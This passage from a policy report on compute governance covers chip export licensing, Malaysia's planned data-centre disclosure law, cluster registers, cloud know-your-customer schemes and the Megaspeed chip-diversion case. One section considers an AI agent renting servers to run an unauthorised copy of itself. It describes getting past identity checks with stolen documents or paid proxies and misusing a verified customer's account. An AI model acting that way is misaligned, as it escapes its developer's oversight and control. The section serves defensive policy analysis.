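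*NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76* (2025), a notice to exporters, described the universal version as being for data centres that own their computing capacity. If BIS had applied that description literally to the five-country chain, the finance company would have been the candidate, even though it does not run the machines. But the new terms did address the purpose of the work. According to the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, holders would have needed BIS's permission to rent out capacity for training advanced models outside the United States and its close allies.

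These changes were part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a wider set of controls from the last days of the Biden administration. BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule and announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule and also removed the Data Center VEU, according to Holland & Knight.

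The new rule depends on how a data centre uses its chips and for whom. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that chips already installed abroad can need fresh authorisation if the operator starts providing large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. BIS can also still attach conditions about customers to individual export licences. For example, its January 2026 rule on chip exports to China requires the recipient to screen for unauthorised remote users. However, BIS has given up having a single file on each approved site that covers its security plan, chip inventory and customers.

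### Malaysia's planned disclosure law

As a host country, Malaysia plans to require data centres by law to disclose how much electricity they use and how many GPUs they import, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 12 November 2026. The government also wants to know who operates each centre, where it is and which large cloud companies are behind it, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). Malaysia has approved 117 data centre projects, of which 55 are operating.

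The immediate concern is smuggling. Johari said some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, brought in GPUs and then re-exported them. He was more cautious in a later interview in Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, saying he had not yet seen documents proving that tenants had traded the chips. Investigators planned to check customs records and shipping manifests. If the allegation is right, it shows why a licence held by the landlord would be too weak, since a tenant could remove the chips even if the landlord kept accurate records on its building.

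Malaysia has restricted the export and transit of powerful American AI chips since July 2025, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). A record of imports would let officials check which chips are still in the country. To do this, they would need to identify individual chips, but the minister has not said whether operators must disclose models and serial numbers or whether anyone will inspect the data centres.

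Electricity figures are a poor way to count chips. Tom's Hardware, a technology site, argues that officials could use them to notice discrepancies but could hardly work out the number of chips from power use alone, according to The Vanguard USA. Chips differ in how much power they draw, and an idle chip draws less than a busy one. If a site declares 20,000 advanced GPUs but uses only two megawatts, officials should clearly inspect it. If it uses 15 megawatts, it might have fewer chips than it declared, or just too few customers to keep them busy. Malaysia also plans to charge operators for power capacity they reserve but do not use, which should at least discourage them from reserving far more than they need.

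Johari told The Star that the planned duty covers only GPUs subject to US export controls, according to *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (The Straits Times, 24 November 2026). That limit makes sense for enforcing US restrictions, but it would leave a gap in overseeing dangerous AI, because a cluster built from other chips would not appear in the records, however large it was.

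The Malaysian government knows even less about users than about chips. In the same remarks, Johari said his ministry did not yet have details of operators' customers in China and would collect customer information under the new requirements. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, said this was understandable because operators had never had to disclose their customers and confidentiality agreements bound most of them. He added that colocation operators may know little about who ultimately uses the computing power.

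The legal gap became apparent when Speedmatrix, the Malaysian unit of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, faced allegations that it may have helped channel Nvidia chips to Chinese users. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that Johari first said he could not see which law would justify an investigation if the company bought the GPUs for its own use in data centres. Megaspeed said it took its obligations under US export law extremely seriously. By 24 November, Malaysian agencies were carrying out checks.

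The Digital Ministry expects to present a data centre bill to Parliament in 2027, if the government approves it. The digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, has also discussed requiring operators to report incidents. In Malaysiakini's *政府将立法监管数据中心，研究取缔管制晶片再出口* (2026), he gave the example of a flood damaging a data centre, which the operator currently has no duty to report. The concern in that example is keeping digital services running. The disclosure duty ministers have described so far would give officials more information about data centres but would not require anyone to seek approval for what the machines compute.

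### Registers of large clusters

Some proposals would register large clusters because of the models that developers could train on them. The United States briefly had a national version. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 told companies to report the location and total computing power of any cluster in one data centre capable of 10^20 operations per second, if its internal network was fast enough. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before BIS finalised a permanent reporting rule.

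*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes an international system for stopping training runs above an agreed size. One author is from PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development. The system would combine a global register of chips, records of each change of ownership, identity checks on buyers, limits on chip production and licences. It would also use technical controls built into the chips, such as a cap on the number of operations they can perform in a training run.

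Al Ramiah and colleagues argue that a register is of little use alone. Governments also have to set rules, prevent breaches and check for breaches that went undetected. Income tax works in a similar way, since an employer withholds it before paying the worker and the tax office can still audit the accounts later. For compute, a provider might refuse an unlicensed training run, and an auditor might later compare the provider's logs with the register. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of the hardware controls are not ready, and they do not assume that governments are willing to adopt the plan. The parts of the plan that rely on site registers and records need less new technology than those that rely on redesigned chips.

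Many of these mechanisms come from earlier work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that wants governments to halt progress towards AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. In November 2025, MIRI researchers published their own draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would have to move any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared facilities, where the coalition could monitor its use.

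The American reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second is equivalent to between 50,000 and 100,000 H100s, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. At 40% of its peak speed, a cluster of that capacity could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP, a size at which some proposals begin closer scrutiny, in about three days. A cluster one-tenth as large could complete the run in about a month and would not have to register. Sixteen H100s working at the same efficiency would need about fifty years.

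A register with the American threshold would therefore include the very largest sites but omit many that could train a powerful model. MIRI's limit would cover almost everything useful, but also university departments and small companies with a few servers. The right threshold depends on the register's purpose. A government that only wants to know where the leading developers work can set it high, whereas a treaty meant to prevent training altogether has to account for what a determined violator could do with the largest unregistered cluster.

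Any fixed threshold also becomes less strict as developers find ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel should revise the threshold regularly, lowering it when a model matches earlier performance with less compute. If the regime licensed premises, each reduction would extend it to existing buildings whose owners had done nothing new. The owners would need time to apply, and the regulator would need enough staff to handle all the applications at once.

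### Objections to a compute premises licence

The obvious objection is cost, since operators would have to document their security and customers, and governments would have to recruit inspectors who understand large computer systems. For frontier clusters, the paperwork would cost little compared with the chips, which can run to hundreds of millions of dollars. Delay could cost more, because AI chips lose much of their commercial value as better ones appear. A new nuclear installation in Britain may wait more than a year for its licence. A regulator could reduce the delay by approving the site and the company during construction, then doing a shorter check before the operator switches on the cluster. Disclosure is also risky, because a cloud company's customer list is valuable to its rivals. Tan advised Malaysia to set up a secure and confidential way of reporting first.

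Licensing may also favour large companies, which have lawyers and compliance staff and can spread a fixed cost over many sites. Some evidence comes from a related case, the November 2026 rule, which exempts qualifying American companies from a new licence requirement for chips going to Malaysia and four other countries. Analysts at Kenanga Investment Bank expect demand there to shift towards American customers and operators without links to China, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia's data centres towards American giants* (2026). But that advantage comes from an exemption based on nationality, which a safety licence need not include. A high threshold would exempt most small companies, although a new company trying to build its first frontier-scale cluster would still face the full procedure without an established record.

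Companies could also build new data centres in countries that do not require a licence, though they cannot move existing ones. The Kenanga analysts expect Malaysia to benefit if large cloud companies that face restrictions on building in the United States go abroad. Governments that control the supply of chips could respond by making it depend on the site's licence, wherever the site is. The VEU worked this way, and Johari accepts the principle that anyone who wants American chips must follow American rules. Yet he has said that the United States should vet the buyers and tell Malaysia which companies plan to bring in GPUs. If each government expects the other to do the checking, a site could satisfy both without either examining it closely. This approach also depends on buyers having no good alternative to chips that the licensing countries control.

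The hardest problem may be developers that spread their work over many small sites. Google had already reported training its Gemini Ultra model across several large data centres with very fast links between them when Heim and colleagues, in 2024, still thought a large training run had to take place in one location. Small, distant sites are harder to combine because their chips spend more time waiting for each other's results, so a developer would need more chips to do the same work. A regulator could make splitting less attractive by applying the threshold to all the capacity a company owns or rents, with a simple registration duty for smaller sites. This would mean adding up the capacity of a developer's own buildings if it owns its chips, but if it rents them, the regulator would have to combine records from different providers and recognise the same customer in each.

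## Identifying the cloud customer

To add up one developer's purchases from several compute providers, a regulator needs each provider to know who its customer is. Most proposals for checking compute customers borrow their methods from banks, which can see where their customers' money goes. Cloud providers usually cannot see what their customers are computing.

### How banks check their customers

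When a trading company applies for an account, a bank typically goes through six steps.

1. It identifies the customer, asking for the company's legal name, address and registration number, and for details of the people who will operate the account.

2. It verifies those details against evidence from someone else, such as a passport office or an official company register.

3. It looks for the beneficial owners, the individuals who ultimately own or control the company. American banks generally ask about anyone who owns at least 25% of it, and about someone who controls it in practice.

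4. It rates the risk. A local bakery may get only the basic checks, while a company with owners in several countries may have to explain where its money came from.

5. It monitors the account and compares the payments with the business the customer described.

6. It reports suspicious activity to the government. The bank does not need proof of a crime, and in the United States it must not tell the customer about the report.

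American banks send these reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) describes the international system that supports the banks' work. The Financial Action Task Force, set up by the G7 in 1989, writes common standards and names countries that fail to meet them. The Egmont Group allows 166 national financial intelligence units to exchange information. Compute providers have no comparable system.

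The checks are expensive. One industry estimate, which Egan and Heim cite, put the cost of complying with financial-crime rules in 2022 at $40.7 billion in the United States and $274.1 billion worldwide. These figures cover all compliance, of which KYC is only a part. The US figure is well over a hundred times the $229 million that the 2024 federal budget set aside for FinCEN, the agency that receives financial firms' reports.

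The benefits are harder to measure, because nobody can count the criminals who were deterred from opening an account. The available figures are discouraging. Europol, the EU's police agency, reported in 2017 that investigators followed up only about 10% of suspicious-transaction reports, and that European authorities confiscated about 1% of criminal proceeds. Neither percentage includes the cases in which bank records help convict someone the police caught by other means.

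According to Egan and Heim, most banks also failed to comply with the reporting duties in the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, while American regulators left those duties unenforced. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 then led to a sharp rise in reports, though customers became more evasive.

### Egan and Heim's scheme for large compute customers

Egan and Heim want the US government to apply similar checks to the largest users of AI compute. A provider would have to check only those customers whose total use was going to pass a set number of FLOP, initially about the amount needed for the leading models of 2023. This threshold would have covered only a handful of models at the time. Providers without enough chips for a project of that size would have no duties. The scheme is mainly for cloud companies, but Egan and Heim suggest that large technology companies using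 their own chips could keep similar records.

A high threshold means the scheme creates relatively little extra work for providers. They can estimate a customer's total FLOP from the chip-hours they already bill for. An order worth tens of millions of dollars normally goes through a sales team, which wants to know whether the customer can pay. Egan and Heim also expect most customers to be either far below the threshold or well above it, so providers would have few borderline cases.

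For each customer above the threshold, the provider would collect proof of incorporation, the registered address, a tax number or equivalent, governing documents and the names of directors and senior managers. For key staff and every beneficial owner, it would record full name and aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and government identity number. It would check these details against official registers. It would also ask in general terms what the compute was for and, where relevant, find out who was subletting it.

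The provider would report any customer that matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Egan and Heim suggest that officials could consider these warning signs:

- The customer is on an American sanctions or export blacklist, or comes from a country on the Financial Action Task Force's high-risk list.
- The company, its owners or its board have strong ties to a country of concern, or a senior manager is affiliated with a research institution there.
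- The customer connects from internet addresses in such a country, or sends large amounts of data to or from it.
- The source of its funding is unclear.
- It asks for much more compute than developers normally use for the most advanced models.

Most of these signs relate to nationality, ownership and money. Only an unusually large request is much of a clue to how powerful a model might be. The scheme would therefore be better at finding a disguised foreign military buyer than at finding a well-known American company taking reckless risks.

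A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme. It would help set the threshold, issue guidance, receive the reports and perhaps do its own spot checks. It could order a provider to suspend a customer that broke the rules. Separately, BIS would require providers to get a licence before supplying compute above the threshold to organisations on the Entity List, its blacklist of foreign companies and institutions. Officials would also learn from the reports which companies were working at the frontier. If the government made safety standards mandatory, providers could ask customers to confirm that they complied before giving them access.

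Egan and Heim acknowledge that providers would struggle to verify a customer's stated purpose. Some providers sell "confidential computing", which hides a customer's data even from the provider. The provider would still know how many chips the customer had, how they were connected and how long they ran. These details can help it tell whether the customer is training a model or running a finished one, but not whether the model is dangerous.

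Egan and Heim want providers to share information so that they can detect customers that split their work between providers. American competition law may restrict this sharing. Egan and Heim suggest a cryptographic method called private set intersection, which lets two companies find the names that appear on both their customer lists without revealing the rest. The method would detect a developer that used one name with both companies, but it could miss a developer that used a different subsidiary for each contract unless the providers also compared beneficial owners.

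The identity check itself would add little for the largest customers. Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave already know they are renting to OpenAI. The check is more useful for the millions of chips outside the best-known companies, where a provider may be dealing with a young firm that has unfamiliar owners and a very large budget.

### The US proposal of January 2024

The US government was already planning identity checks for a much wider group of customers. On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to propose rules for verifying the foreign customers of American IaaS providers. The order was a response to hacking. According to the Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), foreign attackers were renting American servers for theft and espionage, then quickly moving to new ones. Some rented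 through foreign resellers that might not record who their customers were.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 told Commerce to make American IaaS providers report when foreign customers used their services to train large AI models that could help with cyber attacks. Providers would also have to ensure that their foreign resellers verified customers. Commerce put the requirements of both orders into one proposed rule on 29 January 2024.

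The proposed rule, reproduced in full in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), would have required every American IaaS provider to have a written customer identification programme. The provider would first establish whether a customer and its beneficial owners were American. If they all were, the rest of the rule would not apply to the account.

For a foreign customer, the provider would collect a name, an address, the places from which the customer would use the service, payment details, an email address, a phone number and the IP addresses used to run the account. It would collect the same information about foreign beneficial owners, meaning anyone who held at least 25% of the customer or exercised substantial control over it. Before opening the account, it would check the identities of the customer and these owners against documents or other evidence until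 it had a "reasonable belief" that it knew who they were. If it couldn't verify them, it would have to set out in its programme when it would refuse, restrict or close the account.

Commerce left out national identity numbers because it thought verifying them would be too burdensome. The proposal required fewer personal details than Egan and Heim's scheme but covered far more customers. The basic check also did not cover the purpose of the compute.

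Providers would have certified their programmes to Commerce every year. They would have reported how many customers they had, how many foreign accounts they had not verified and when they would close those accounts. Commerce could have asked any provider to produce its programme within ten days and ordered it to fix weaknesses.

The proposal also made American providers responsible for their foreign resellers. Each reseller would need its own identification programme, and the provider would send Commerce a yearly certification for it. A provider that learned a reseller was not checking its customers would have to act, and would have to end the relationship within 30 days if the reseller did not correct the problem. In the five-country chain, an American operator would have to make the reseller in D identify the developer in E, but would still depend on the reseller for nearly everything it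 knew about that developer.

A separate part of the proposal would have given providers 15 days to report any transaction that could let a foreign customer train a large AI model with potential uses in cyber attacks, such as finding software vulnerabilities or automating disinformation. The duty would have applied if the provider knew about the training or had good reason to believe it would happen. Commerce planned to define the relevant models later in technical rules, which it could update.

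The report would have identified the customer and its owners, and given the expected number of operations, the start and finish dates and the type of chip. It would also have described how the customer protected its model weights and listed any thefts or other security breaches in the previous four years. In one of the less obvious cases Commerce described, a provider that invested in a foreign AI company by giving it computing credits would have to report if it had reason to believe the company would use them to train such a model. In another, a smaller project could become reportable if its plans changed after training began.

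The proposal would have given officials useful information about foreign developers, but no power to approve or refuse a training run. The reporting deadline was counted from the transaction, so a report could arrive after training had started, whereas the UN Scientific Advisory Board's scheme requires notice beforehand. The reporting duty did not cover American developers.

Providers could apply for an exemption from the identification programme if they had a good system for detecting abuse. The system would look for signs of a stolen identity, unusual account activity and other suspicious behaviour, and respond by contacting the customer, suspending the account or calling the police. Commerce would also consider whether the provider cooperated with investigations and took part in an industry group to share warning signs. An exempt provider would still have had to report foreign training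 of large models.

The government could also have used two "special measures" to restrict or ban accounts, one for customers in a country from which many people used or resold American IaaS for cyber attacks, and the other for a particular foreign person with a record of doing so. Either measure would have lasted up to a year unless Commerce renewed it, and providers would have had at least 180 days to comply. That is a long time given that hackers, according to Commerce, quickly replace one rented server with another.

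### Objections to the proposal

The Department of Commerce had first asked for views in September 2021 and received 21 comments. According to the department, many respondents supported keeping customer records across a wide range of services, but some thought that skilled attackers would evade identity checks. Others worried about the cost and about conflicts with European and Californian privacy law. Some expected the special measures to drive foreign customers to providers in other countries.

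The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade association whose members are mostly small and medium-sized companies, asked Commerce to withdraw the 2024 proposal. It had an interest in avoiding new costs, but several of its objections have merit.

The strongest objection is that the proposal was too broad. It defined IaaS as any service that provides computing resources on which customers can run software that is "not predefined". Commerce said this included content delivery networks, which store copies of web pages close to their readers, and the services that translate web addresses into the numbers computers use. The coalition argued that customers cannot run their own software on either. It also feared that providers would have to identify people who only wanted to write a blog. None of these services is much use for training a frontier model, but the proposal set no minimum amount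 of compute that would have exempted them from the identity checks.

The coalition also objected on privacy grounds. A provider cannot tell which customers are foreign without checking all of them, so a rule about foreigners would lead it to gather and keep personal details about Americans too. The coalition warned that this would "require everyone in effect to get a license to use the Internet". That exaggerates Commerce's proposal, which would not have required providers to verify Americans as thoroughly as foreigners. But Commerce did expect providers to collect the same basic details from every prospective customer.

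Commerce estimated that each identity review would take 20 minutes and cost $39. The coalition contrasted this with a 2022 survey of global banks, in which a KYC review took 31 to 210 days and cost $500 to $4,500. The survey came from Fenergo, which sells compliance software, and a bank's review of a corporate client is much more thorough than the check Commerce had in mind. But Commerce's estimate may still be too low for a foreign company whose owners are hard to trace.

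The coalition argued that there was no good evidence the checks would work. It quoted a 2023 report to the President by the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, a group of industry executives. The committee concluded that identity checks on foreign customers were unlikely to reduce hackers' use of American servers and could cause friction with allies. Its members' companies would have had to pay for the checks, but their scepticism is plausible because a hacker needs only a cheap server for a few days and can rent it with a stolen identity.

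Someone training a frontier model needs thousands of chips for weeks, and a false identity is much harder to keep up through a negotiation over tens of millions of dollars. The cost of checks also matters less at that scale, since even a $4,500 review would add less than 0.01 per cent to a $50 million order. The coalition's objections are therefore much stronger against checking every cloud account than against checking the few customers that Egan and Heim have in mind.

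One of the coalition's requests was to let providers rely on customers' own statements about whether they were training a reportable model. This would have spared providers from inspecting private work, but it would have weakened even a narrow scheme, because a developer hiding a training run could sign a false statement.

### What happened to the proposal

The proposal appears to have stalled after President Trump revoked Order 14110 in January 2025. AGORA, an unofficial archive of AI policy, lists it as proposed, based on a text collected in March 2025. Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule or formally withdrawn the proposal since then. American providers do not have to follow a proposed rule.

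The revocation of Order 14110 removed the legal basis for the training reports and for the explicit duty to make foreign resellers check their customers. It left in place Order 13984, which Trump himself had signed and which is the basis for the main identity checks, the exemptions and the special measures. Order 13984 also mentions "sub-lessees" of American services, so Commerce might be able to argue that it covers some customers of resellers. A new rule requiring reports on AI training would need a different legal basis.

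In March 2026, Commerce withdrew a draft rule that would have required American approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). That draft covered chip sales, and its withdrawal did not affect the earlier 2024 proposal on cloud customers.

### Customer checks in India and Europe

India already has a broad customer-identification rule. In April 2022 its computer emergency response team, CERT-In, ordered data centres, cloud companies and providers of virtual private networks (VPNs) to record each customer's validated name and address, ownership and purpose in hiring the service. Several large VPN companies removed their servers from India in response. This supports the American coalition's warning about lost business, at least for services that people buy for privacy. AI developers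 have more reason to care about the price of chips and how soon they can get them than about privacy.

The EU's AI Act places its duties for the most powerful models on their developers. It does not require compute providers to identify their customers. A European regulator can therefore ask a known developer about its model, but cloud companies don't routinely send the regulator reports that might reveal a developer it doesn't know about.

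### The conditions on H200 sales to China

The United States adopted some customer checks in January 2026 as part of its rule on chip sales to China. BIS's default had been to refuse licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200. It now considers applications to export them from the United States to China or Macau case by case, if the exporter meets certain conditions (Federal Register, 2026).

The exporter must get a description of KYC procedures from the company receiving the chips and send it to BIS. These procedures must prevent remote access by military and military-intelligence users, organisations on the Entity List, and anyone who would use the chips for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. The exporter must also list any intended IaaS users who are in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in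 one of them.

If the recipient rents out computing power, the conditions extend to the models that its customers train. The exporter must verify that the recipient and those customers will not give barred users remote access to a model trained on the chips. They must also not transfer the model's weights to any user not disclosed in the licence application, unless BIS authorises it. Read literally, this would stop a Chinese developer from publishing the weights for anyone to download, as many Chinese developers do.

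The rule's accompanying explanation calls for "rigorous" KYC procedures, but the regulation itself only requires a description of them. Unlike the 2024 proposal, it does not specify which documents the recipient must collect or how to verify them. The recipient will often be a Chinese company, which would have to refuse service to China's military because a foreign government requires it. Such a company has little reason to look closely at a customer that might be acting for the military.

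BIS plans to confirm exporters' statements routinely by any method it considers appropriate, but it does not explain how it would check who is remotely using a data centre in China. The rule is much stricter about the hardware. An independent US laboratory must test samples from every shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter claims.

The four sets of customer checks differ most in whom they cover and in whether anyone has to ask what the compute is for.

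| Scheme | Customers checked | Is purpose covered? | What the government receives | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim | Users of frontier-scale compute | Yes, in outline | Reports on high-risk customers | Proposal by researchers |
| US proposal, January 2024 | All foreign IaaS customers | Only for training large AI models | Yearly certifications and reports of large foreign training runs | Apparently never finalised |
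| India's directions, 2022 | All customers of covered services | Yes | Records when officials ask for them | In force |
| US rule on H200-class chips, January 2026 | Remote users of chips exported to China | Only to exclude military and weapons uses | A description of the procedures and a list of users linked to eight places | Took effect in January 2026 |

### What an identity check shows about intent

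A provider that verifies a customer's name can check it against a blacklist and knows whom to hold responsible if something goes wrong, but learns little about what the customer plans to do. The FBI's suspect in the anthrax attacks had authorised access to the pathogen. A developer with a clean record could likewise misuse its compute or accidentally train a dangerous model.

Asking customers why they want the chips helps a provider only a little. Suppose two biotechnology companies each rent 5,000 chips for three months to train a model that designs proteins. Both say it is for drug discovery, but one also wants to design toxins. The provider would see similar orders and patterns of use from both. To tell them apart, someone would have to examine the training data, test the finished model or hear from an employee.

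A provider can more easily notice a false description. If a customer says it will run a customer-service chatbot but uses thousands of chips together for weeks in a pattern typical of training, the provider has good reason to ask questions. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a change of plan, but if the customer lied, officials can often prove the lie more easily than a plan to cause harm. A bank's suspicious-activity report similarly gives investigators somewhere to start.

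Identity checks are therefore more useful for keeping chips from restricted users than for overseeing dangerous development. An official concerned with safety needs to know what a model can do and how well its developer protects it. An identity check helps mostly by showing which developer to ask.

### Whether an AI agent could rent its own compute

An AI agent is a system that uses a model to carry out tasks with little human direction. An agent could in principle rent a server and run a copy of its own model there without its developer's permission. Egan and Heim raise this possibility in a footnote, comparing the agent to a computer worm that seeks out more machines. They want providers to ensure that anyone who gets compute is a legitimate legal entity. An agent has no passport and cannot own a company in its own right, so a reliable check should at least stop it from opening an account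 under its own identity.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has studied the skills an agent would need to replicate itself, such as obtaining compute, copying a model's weights and keeping the copy running. In results it published in 2025, models could rent servers from cloud providers but struggled to pass KYC checks. The results suggest that the checks were an obstacle at the time, but they are weak evidence about current agents because the institute tested the skills separately and the models were much less capable than today's.

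An agent could try to get around the check as a human criminal would, by using stolen documents, paying someone to open the account or looking for a provider that asks few questions. A stricter check, such as a live video interview, would make this harder but also cost more and annoy legitimate customers.

Egan and Heim's main scheme would probably not cover this case, because running a copy of a model takes far fewer chips than training one, so the agent's rental would be well below the threshold. The 2024 proposal would have applied to small accounts, but it required full verification only for foreign customers. An agent could have claimed to be American, and the provider would have decided how much checking counted as the "reasonable due diligence" the proposal required. To stop agents from opening accounts, providers would need to run some kind of identity check on nearly everyone, which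 is what the Internet Infrastructure Coalition objected to.

Even checking every customer's identity would not stop an agent that already has access to a legitimate customer's account. Companies routinely let software start and stop servers, and some give AI agents the same permission. If an agent used that permission to run an unauthorised copy of its model, the provider would see a request from a company it had already verified. The company or the provider could then discover the copy only by monitoring the account, perhaps by noticing an unexpected server or a larger bill.

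## Resellers, subsidiaries and shell companies

A compute provider can verify its customer correctly and still not know who uses the chips. The customer may be a reseller, a subsidiary of a company the provider would have refused, a newly formed company, or a developer that trains models for other people. All four are common in business, but each can hide a user who could not get the compute openly.

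When a provider sells through a reseller, its customer is the reseller rather than the user. Large companies set up subsidiaries in the countries where they trade, and a subsidiary's registration certificate may not mention its parent. A new company has no history to check, and may be either a start-up with wealthy investors or a shell company, which has no real business of its own. A contract developer rents chips in its own name, trains a model to a client's specification and gives the client the weights. The client never logs in, so even close monitoring of the account would identify only the developer.

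### Where the information stops

In the five-country chain described earlier, the developer in country E could be working for an undisclosed client. Each company could then know its own customer well and still not know about the client.

| Party | Its customer | What it can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property company (A) | Operator | Rent, electricity use, who enters the building | Who rents the servers |
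| Finance company (C) | Operator | Which chips it leased, and the payments | Who rents the servers |
| Operator (B) | Reseller | The reseller's owners, total chip-hours, how the chips are connected, traffic in and out | The developer's name |
| Reseller (D) | Developer | The developer's papers, payments and orders | The client, unless the developer names it |
| Developer (E) | Client | The specification, and where the weights go | What the client will do with the model |

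The operator has the best technical evidence, but the reseller knows more about who the customers are. If the operator notices 4,000 chips working on one job for six weeks, it cannot tell which of the reseller's customers is responsible. The reseller could look up the name, but if it only handles sales and billing, it may not know that the job is a training run. They could combine what they know, but the reseller has a reason to refuse, because the operator might use the reseller's customer list to sell to those customers directly.

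Neither of them would learn about the client this way, because that information is in a private contract between the developer and the client.

### The Global Shell Games experiment

*Global Shell Games*, by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, reports a field experiment that provides the best evidence on how easily someone can hide behind a company. They posed as 21 fictitious consultants and emailed 7,466 enquiries to 3,773 corporate service providers (firms that set up and sell companies) in 182 countries. Each consultant wanted a company, stressed confidentiality and asked what identity documents the firm needed. International standards require that the authorities be able to trace a company to its real owner, which usually depends on these firms keeping proof of identity.

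The researchers randomly assigned different versions of the email. In the baseline version, the consultant came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. In a version meant to suggest corruption, the consultant came from a country such as Uzbekistan or Equatorial Guinea and worked in government procurement. In a version meant to suggest terrorist financing, the consultant was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Yemen or Palestine who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. Other versions mentioned the rules or the penalties for breaking them, or offered extra money for confidentiality.

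Findley and colleagues counted a reply as compliant if the firm asked for a certified copy of official photo identification. Of the replies, 48% offered a company without asking for this, including 22% that asked for no identity documents at all. The other 52% included many firms that refused the business. The team's later figures imply that only about a quarter of replies asked for certified identification.

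On average, a customer had to approach about 12 firms outside the United States to get an offer with no identity check. The average was about 25 in tax havens but about eight in rich countries. A consultant whose profile suggested corruption needed about as many attempts as the baseline consultant (11.3 against 11.5), while one whose profile suggested terrorist financing needed 18.5.

About half the international enquiries and over three-quarters of the American ones got no answer. Some firms might have been avoiding a suspicious customer, so the researchers sent those that had never replied a harmless note asking whether they were still in business. More than 90% did not answer that either. A more serious limitation is that the researchers never completed a purchase, and some firms might have asked for documents before completing the sale.

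The team repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports that the share of enquiries that led to an offer with no identity check rose from 8.7% to 10%, while the share that led to a request for certified identification fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The team approached a different pool of firms this time, so the apparent decline in compliance may not be real, but they found no sign of improvement after a decade of stricter rules.

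A compute provider may not be able to rely on checks by a customer's bank. For *Banking bad?* (2024), Findley, Nielson and Sharman asked banks around the world to open accounts for shell companies with different levels of apparent risk. The banks treated the risky and the harmless companies almost alike. A company that has both a registration certificate and a bank account may therefore have passed only two weak checks.

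### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International is the Singapore cloud company whose Malaysian unit, Speedmatrix, came under investigation in Malaysia. It was founded in 2015 as 7Road International and renamed in March 2023, according to business filings described in Head Topics' *US Scrutinizes Megaspeed Over Nvidia Chip Diversion and Alice Huang Spy Allegations*. It is wholly owned by Swiftdata, a Singapore company formed in October 2023 that has the same office address and company secretary. Megaspeed's assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue from nothing to $294 million.

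One of Megaspeed's customers was the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which rented the use of Nvidia hardware through it, according to Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links*. The US government allowed such rentals for years. Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, also provided Megaspeed with millions of dollars in capital. The Straits Times' *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* reports that in June 2024 Speedmatrix pledged computer equipment and intellectual property to Apex as security for contractual obligations.

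Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* summarises a New York Times investigation from October 2025. The newspaper alleged that Megaspeed spent roughly $2 billion on Nvidia processors and either gave Chinese companies remote access to them or re-exported them to China. Remote use was generally permitted at the time, but sending restricted chips to China without a licence was not.

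The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that June, the same month American officials and Singapore police carried out an on-site check and interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, but neither department had announced charges by late November 2026.

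On 23 November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed, Apex and five other companies to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion and did not claim that any diversion had occurred. The listing therefore does not prove the newspaper's allegation.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It has hired an American law firm to count its GPUs and review its compliance, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Alibaba calls the listing of Apex "erroneous" and says Apex has never diverted restricted chips. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, has said there is no evidence that the hardware left his country. Singapore's prime minister said the authorities there investigated Huang and released her because they had no basis for prosecution, according to The News International's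 *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation*. The authorities are still investigating whether Megaspeed broke Singapore law.

### Two other cases

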